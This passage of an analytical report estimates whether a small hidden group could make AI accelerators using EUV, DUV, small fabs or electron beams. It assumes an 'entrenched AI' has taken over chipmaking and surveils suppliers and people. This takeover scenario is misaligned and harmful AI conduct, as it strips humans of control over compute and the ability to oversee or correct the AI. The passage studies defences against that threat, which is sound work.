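A 5 nm chip might need 14 layers printed with EUV. The batch would then take 1,400 × 14 / 5, or about 3,900 hours, which is five to six months of continuous running. This project could accept a machine that slow, although no commercial fab would.

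The result is similar for immersion DUV. Producing the same computing capacity in the form of Ascend 950s, at about 7 nm, would take up to 5,600 wafers. If each wafer needed 50 exposures and the machine did 100 exposures an hour, well below the speed of ASML's machines, one machine would finish in about four months. A new immersion machine from ASML costs nearly $90 million, far less than 40,000 smuggled H100s.

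The project would not need to fill factories with machines, as China is trying to do, but it would need to print chips accurately. The calculation assumes that the slow machine prints as well as ASML's and that the rest of the fab works as well as TSMC's. If the fab got a tenth as many working chips per wafer, the EUV batch would take four and a half years. China's EUV prototype has so far produced no working chips.

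Yield depends heavily on people who have done the work before. The AI Futures Project credits Liang Mong Song, who left TSMC and later became joint head of SMIC, with raising SMIC's 14 nm yield from 3% to 95% in less than a year, which means about 30 times as many working chips from the same number of wafers. One or two such people would help a project much more than extra machines would, but an adversary would also watch them most closely.

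### What a covert project would lose and keep

China and East Germany had several advantages that a secret group would have to replace:

| | China | East Germany | Covert project |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands of engineers | A state research centre and two large toolmakers | Perhaps a few dozen |
| Money | A national chip fund with $48 billion to spend in its current phase | Billions over 12 years | Limited by what it can hide |
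| Foreign equipment | Imported machines, second-hand parts | Embargoed equipment from the Stasi | Second-hand machines at Level 1, very little at Level 2 |
| Fabs for testing | SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT | The Dresden research centre | A friendly fab at Level 1, none at Level 2 |
| Who must not find out | Foreign governments | Western governments | Nearly everyone, including suppliers |

The difference in the last row may hurt a covert project most. Stanciuc quotes an analyst at the research firm Bernstein as saying that China's DUV effort needs thousands of vendors and customers to move together under one central organiser. Huawei can tell a lens maker what it wants, but a covert project would have to order the lens under a false pretext and could not explain why the first one was wrong. It would face the same problem with thousands of other parts.

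China's EUV project also shows how hard it is to keep a secret of this size. People worked on it under false identities in guarded buildings, and the Chinese state could punish anyone who talked. Reuters still found several people willing to describe the project within a year of the prototype's completion. An entrenched AI could offer such people far more than a journalist can.

The project would still have some advantages that ASML lacked when it began. The basic method for EUV is public, along with decades of research papers, so nobody would have to repeat ASML's early attempt to use xenon instead of tin. The group could use open-weight AI models stored on a hard drive to interpret those papers and write control software, and could draw on the expertise of retired engineers. These resources would help the group understand an EUV machine, but it would still have to make the parts, including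 the mirrors.

Existing machines are more useful. The NXT:1980Di, the ASML model that China bought in large numbers, can make 7 nm chips. At Level 1 a project might buy one second-hand or get time on one, but at Level 2 it would have little chance of either. Because ASML would belong to the adversary, the machine would have to run without ASML's parts, software updates or repair staff.

Building new machines from nothing would take too long. A small group that somehow matched China's pace would not have its first EUV chips until the 2030s. Meanwhile, the adversary's stock of chips would be 32 times as large after ten years even if it only doubled every two years, which is much slower than the world's stock grows now.

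China's own programme could still help a covert project at Level 1. If ASML stopped servicing the machines in Chinese fabs, Chinese-made ones could let SMIC keep working. But at 20 machines a year, China would need nine years just to replace the DUV machines it imported between 2021 and 2024. A project that hoped to buy chips from SMIC should buy them in the first few years, while the ASML machines there still run.

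## What could a small hidden workshop make?

A small workshop could make working transistors and perhaps a very simple processor, but not AI accelerators in useful numbers. The largest circuits reported from very small production lines have about a thousand transistors, while an H100 has roughly 80 billion. Electron-beam machines can draw patterns as fine as an H100's without masks or EUV, but an ordinary machine would take weeks to draw a single chip. These limits are mostly physical, so they apply no matter how closely the adversary is watching.

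### Chips from a garage and a classroom

Sam Zeloof, who made the best-known home-made chips, built a six-transistor amplifier in a garage in 2018 while still at high school. Zeloof's *Second IC :)* describes a later chip with 100 transistors. Each transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, is 10 micrometres (µm), or 10,000 nm, long. One piece of silicon held 1,200 of these transistors, about half as many as Intel's first processor had in 1971.

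Zeloof made 15 of the chips and knew of one in which every transistor worked and two in which about 80% did. Zeloof needed no clean room but did need to buy factory-made wafers that already carried the gate's insulating layer and the silicon layer above it. Making the insulating layer is the most fragile part of the process.

Students at Carnegie Mellon University have since turned this into a project called Hacker Fab, which publishes its designs for other groups to copy. *Hacker Fab* (Bourcart and Hakim, 2023) describes the first workshop as having 12 people, 600 square feet of space and 4.5 kilowatts of power, at a cost of $70,000. One production run took about ten hours, half of it spent depositing metal.

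*A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's lithography machine, which costs about $3,000. It shines near-ultraviolet light through a modified video projector and a microscope lens, so a computer image replaces the mask. It can print 2 µm features but aligns layers only to within 5 µm. Students have used it to make hundreds of devices, including transistors with 5 µm gates. Groups at two other universities have built copies, but Bourcart and Hakim warn that a new workshop's chips won't work the first time, because some important details become apparent only when someone else tries the recipe.

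### Half-inch wafers

Japan's Minimal Fab is the most advanced of these small production lines. Its machines are about 30 cm wide and process wafers only 12.5 mm across. Each machine keeps its own interior clean, so the building doesn't need a clean room. 永田 (2023), in *ミニマルファブによるチップレット開発が進むか*, says that a complete line of 20-odd machines can draw features 0.5 µm wide and costs about ¥500 million, or nearly $4 million at the time. *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production*, a sales page from Yokogawa, gives prices of up to several billion yen.

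The line has produced working circuits. JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) reports that one of the space agency's circuit engineers operated the machines and made a circuit of about 1,000 transistors, which stored four bits and passed them along. Yokogawa did the same in 2021 and found that all of the roughly 1,000 transistors worked after packaging.

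| | Finest features | Largest circuit reported | Cost of the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeloof's garage chip | 10 µm gates | 100 transistors | – |
| Hacker Fab | 5 µm gates | Single transistors | $70,000 |
| Minimal Fab | 0.5 µm lines | About 1,000 transistors | About $4 million |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC's 5 nm family | 80 billion transistors | Billions of dollars |

Intel's first processor fitted about 2,200 transistors on 12 square millimetres. At that density, 80 billion transistors would cover some 440 square metres. Defects are as serious a problem. For a circuit of 1,000 transistors to have an even chance of working, no more than about one transistor in 1,400 can fail. With 80 billion, the limit is about one in 115 billion, although real accelerators can tolerate some faults because they have spare units.

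Even a much better Minimal Fab would fall far short. Intel's 1994 Pentium, made with 0.6 µm features, could do at most about 100 million floating-point operations a second, so matching one H100 would take ten million of them. A chip built only for matrix calculations might be a hundred times faster, but matching the H100 would still take 100,000 chips. A workshop that finished ten a day would need 27 years to make them.

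### Drawing with electrons

An electron-beam machine can draw finer features than a projector can. It works much like a scanning electron microscope. Lenses focus the electrons onto a tiny spot, and electric or magnetic fields steer that spot across a wafer coated with resist. The machine switches the beam off wherever the pattern should be blank. It needs no mask, so changing the design only means changing a computer file.

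The spot can be extremely small. LaPedus, in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, mentions a commercial machine with a resolution below 5 nm. Officials in the Chinese city of Hangzhou claim 8 nm lines for a new machine called Xizhi, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. But the beam has to cover the pattern point by point, and the time this takes follows from the electric charge that the resist needs:

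writing time = dose × area / beam current

A typical dose is 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. For a die of 8 square centimetres, about the size of an H100's, and a beam of 10 nanoamperes:

(100 × 10⁻⁶ × 8) / (10 × 10⁻⁹) = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

That is the time to expose one layer completely. Real patterns leave much of the area blank, but a modern chip has dozens of layers. If a chip had 60 layers and the beam exposed 30% of each, writing it would take 400 hours, or 17 days. Even if every chip worked, one machine would need almost 70 years to write 1,500 of them, the low estimate of what the covert project requires.

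A stronger beam would be faster, but electrons repel each other, so a denser beam spreads out and blurs the pattern. A more sensitive resist needs fewer electrons but gives rougher edges. At the dose above, about 620 electrons land on each square 10 nm across, and random variation changes that number by about 4%. At a tenth of that dose, only 62 land there and the variation grows to 13%.

Zeloof made his own machine by converting an electron microscope to draw patterns, but found its 12-bit control electronics far too coarse. Twelve bits give 4,096 positions in each direction, so with 10 nm steps the beam can reach an area only 41 µm wide. To cover one large die, the workshop would have to join nearly 480,000 of these areas and line up every wire that crosses an edge.

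### How much would more beams help?

De Boer (2023), in *Multi e-beam direct write*, notes that speed, never resolution, held electron beams back. The obvious remedy is to use more beams. LaPedus describes a new machine from the US company Multibeam that has 18 columns, each with its own beam, and draws features down to 30 nm. It is ten times as productive as a single-beam machine, so it would cut the 22 hours to a little over two. Multibeam intends it for packaging, optical chips and other specialised products, and a Taiwanese university expects to receive one in 2027.

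The fastest electron-beam machines write the masks that other lithography machines use. The newest model from the Austrian company IMS has 590,000 beams (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026, *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing*). Writing one EUV mask takes 14 to 18 hours, according to a Samsung speaker cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development*. The patterned part of a mask measures about 10 by 13 cm, so these machines cover roughly 8 square centimetres an hour.

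At that speed, one layer of a large die would take an hour. Writing all 60 layers of 1,500 chips would take one machine about ten years. Writing only the roughly 14 layers that a 5 nm process prints with EUV would take just under two and a half years. Both figures are optimistic, because patterns on a mask are four times as large as on the finished chip, and writing directly on the wafer would require a finer beam.

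A hidden workshop is also very unlikely to own such a machine. Trojer and colleagues name Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC among the manufacturers that depend on these machines. An entrenched AI would control three of those companies even at Level 1. In the second case, the workshop would still need a good optical machine for the remaining layers, so it would no longer be small.

A slow machine is more useful if it has to draw each pattern only once. In nanoimprint lithography, a machine presses a patterned template into soft resist. The template is the same size as the chip, so a single beam could write one in 22 hours or less, and the workshop could then stamp many copies. LaPedus reports that Canon's nanoimprint machines reach 15 nm or better without any special light source. They have trouble aligning each layer with the one below, and manufacturers use them mainly for niche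 products. For a workshop with few machines and plenty of time, nanoimprint still looks like the best of the poor options for printing fine features in quantity.

### New machines, and the chips they have made

Several companies and laboratories want to make chip production smaller or cheaper. One is Fab2, which Zeloof and the chip designer Jim Keller founded in 2022 as Atomic Semi. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*, the company designs and builds all its own tools, including pumps and valves, and plans to mass-produce complete small fabs that use electron beams. It had around 84 employees in May 2026. The evidence that the idea works is still Zeloof's work in his garage, where the article says he made features as small as about 300 nm. A group that bought one of these fabs before the takeover would avoid years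 of toolmaking, but its electron beam would still be slow.

The US start-up Substrate announced an X-ray lithography machine in October 2025. X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, so they can in principle print finer features. The company showed test patterns but no working chip. The machine also relies on a particle accelerator, which would be hard to hide.

Researchers at SLAC, a US national laboratory, want to send electrons through a mask to expose a whole pattern at once, which would remove the main cause of the delay. Stanford OTL's *Nanoscale Lithography*, a university page meant to attract partners, says the method would match the resolution and speed of EUV at a tenth of the cost. The team has not finished its proof-of-concept tests. A group at Peking University is working on a related method that uses a mask made of gold nanoparticles (Wu, Li and colleagues, *High-Throughput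 Diffuse Electron Projection Lithography*).

None of these efforts has publicly produced anything close to an accelerator. If electron projection or X-ray lithography worked, the first customers would probably be large companies, and an entrenched AI could buy or seize the technology just as easily. A covert project would benefit only if the machines became cheap and common before the takeover.

### What the workshop would have to buy

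A workshop needs much more than a lithography machine. The table's last column is a judgement about Level 2, where the adversary controls all chipmaking and its records.

| Purchase | What it is for | How visible |
|---|---|---|
| Pure silicon wafers | The base of every chip | Low if second-hand, high if new |
| Photoresist | Taking the pattern from the light | High |
| Silane and etching gases | Adding silicon layers and cutting patterns | High |
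| Pumps, valves and vacuum chambers | Depositing metal, etching and electron beams | Moderate |
| Used electron microscope | Drawing patterns and inspecting chips | Moderate |

Zeloof found 25 ready-coated wafers on eBay for $45, which was enough for a lifetime of hobby chips. Photoresist was the one major chemical that was hard to get, because no supplier would ship it to a home address. Zeloof tried to make a 1950s photoresist but didn't finish. An electron-beam workshop could avoid this problem, since dissolved acrylic works as an electron-beam resist.

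Gases are harder to replace. The usual way to add a silicon layer uses silane, which is toxic and explosive. Zeloof avoided it by using pre-coated wafers, but a workshop that wanted to add the layer itself would need silane or an untested substitute. According to Yokogawa's page, a new Minimal Fab has to deal with rules on toxic substances and high-pressure gas, so a legal buyer would leave paperwork.

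Vacuum equipment has many other uses in laboratories and industry, so a university or repair business could order a plasma etcher, which cuts patterns with an electrically charged gas, without attracting much notice. The Hacker Fab documentation lists one at $17,400. Small wafers also reduce the amount of chemicals needed, and 永田 says that a Minimal Fab uses only 10 millilitres for each wash.

The workshop's electricity use would be unlikely to expose it. Hacker Fab draws 4.5 kilowatts, about as much as two or three electric heaters, whereas 1,500 H100e need between 1 and 2 megawatts. Even under the close surveillance of Level 3, a silane delivery or a supplier who talks would be a greater risk than the workshop's power use.

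### Is there anything worth making?

Most repair parts are not worth making. The transistors, capacitors and connectors that fail on circuit cards are cheap and have thousands of ordinary uses, so a project could buy them in bulk. A small workshop could not make the high-bandwidth memory that failed in Delta's H100s.

A simple trusted processor is a better candidate. The 6502, which ran several home computers of the 1970s, had about 3,500 transistors, only a few times more than the largest working circuit made in a Minimal Fab. A chip like that could cut the power if an accelerator started to send data at the wrong time. It could not check an accelerator's arithmetic, because even the quick test for matrix multiplication would need about 370 billion operations a second to keep up with one H100. Old microcontrollers bought before the takeover would do the same job for a dollar or two each,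 so making new ones would make sense only if those ran out or the project had reason to distrust them.

The workshop's electron microscope may be more useful than its lithography. It could photograph small parts of a suspicious chip or find a broken connection, but a complete inspection would still take years.

Packaging is the most ambitious job that might be within reach. The wiring that joins a computing die to its memory is roughly half a micrometre wide, close to what a Minimal Fab can draw and much coarser than anything inside the die. A project with stolen dies and memory stacks might try to join them itself. It would need larger equipment, because the die alone is bigger than the Minimal Fab's half-inch wafer, and the wiring covers an even larger area. It would also have to make many thousands of tiny connections without a fault, and each failure would ruin parts it could not replace.

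Small workshops have begun to work on chips that larger factories started. In *Laser Microjet Cutting of 0.5-inch Wafers for Minimal Fab and ASIC Prototyping*, Sumi, Shimamoto and colleagues at the University of Tokyo cut half-inch pieces out of ordinary 200 mm wafers so that a Minimal Fab could continue the processing. At Level 1, a project could use the same approach to add the last, coarse wiring layers to a security chip or other small chip from an older fab, so that the fab never has the full design. Accelerator dies are too large for this approach.
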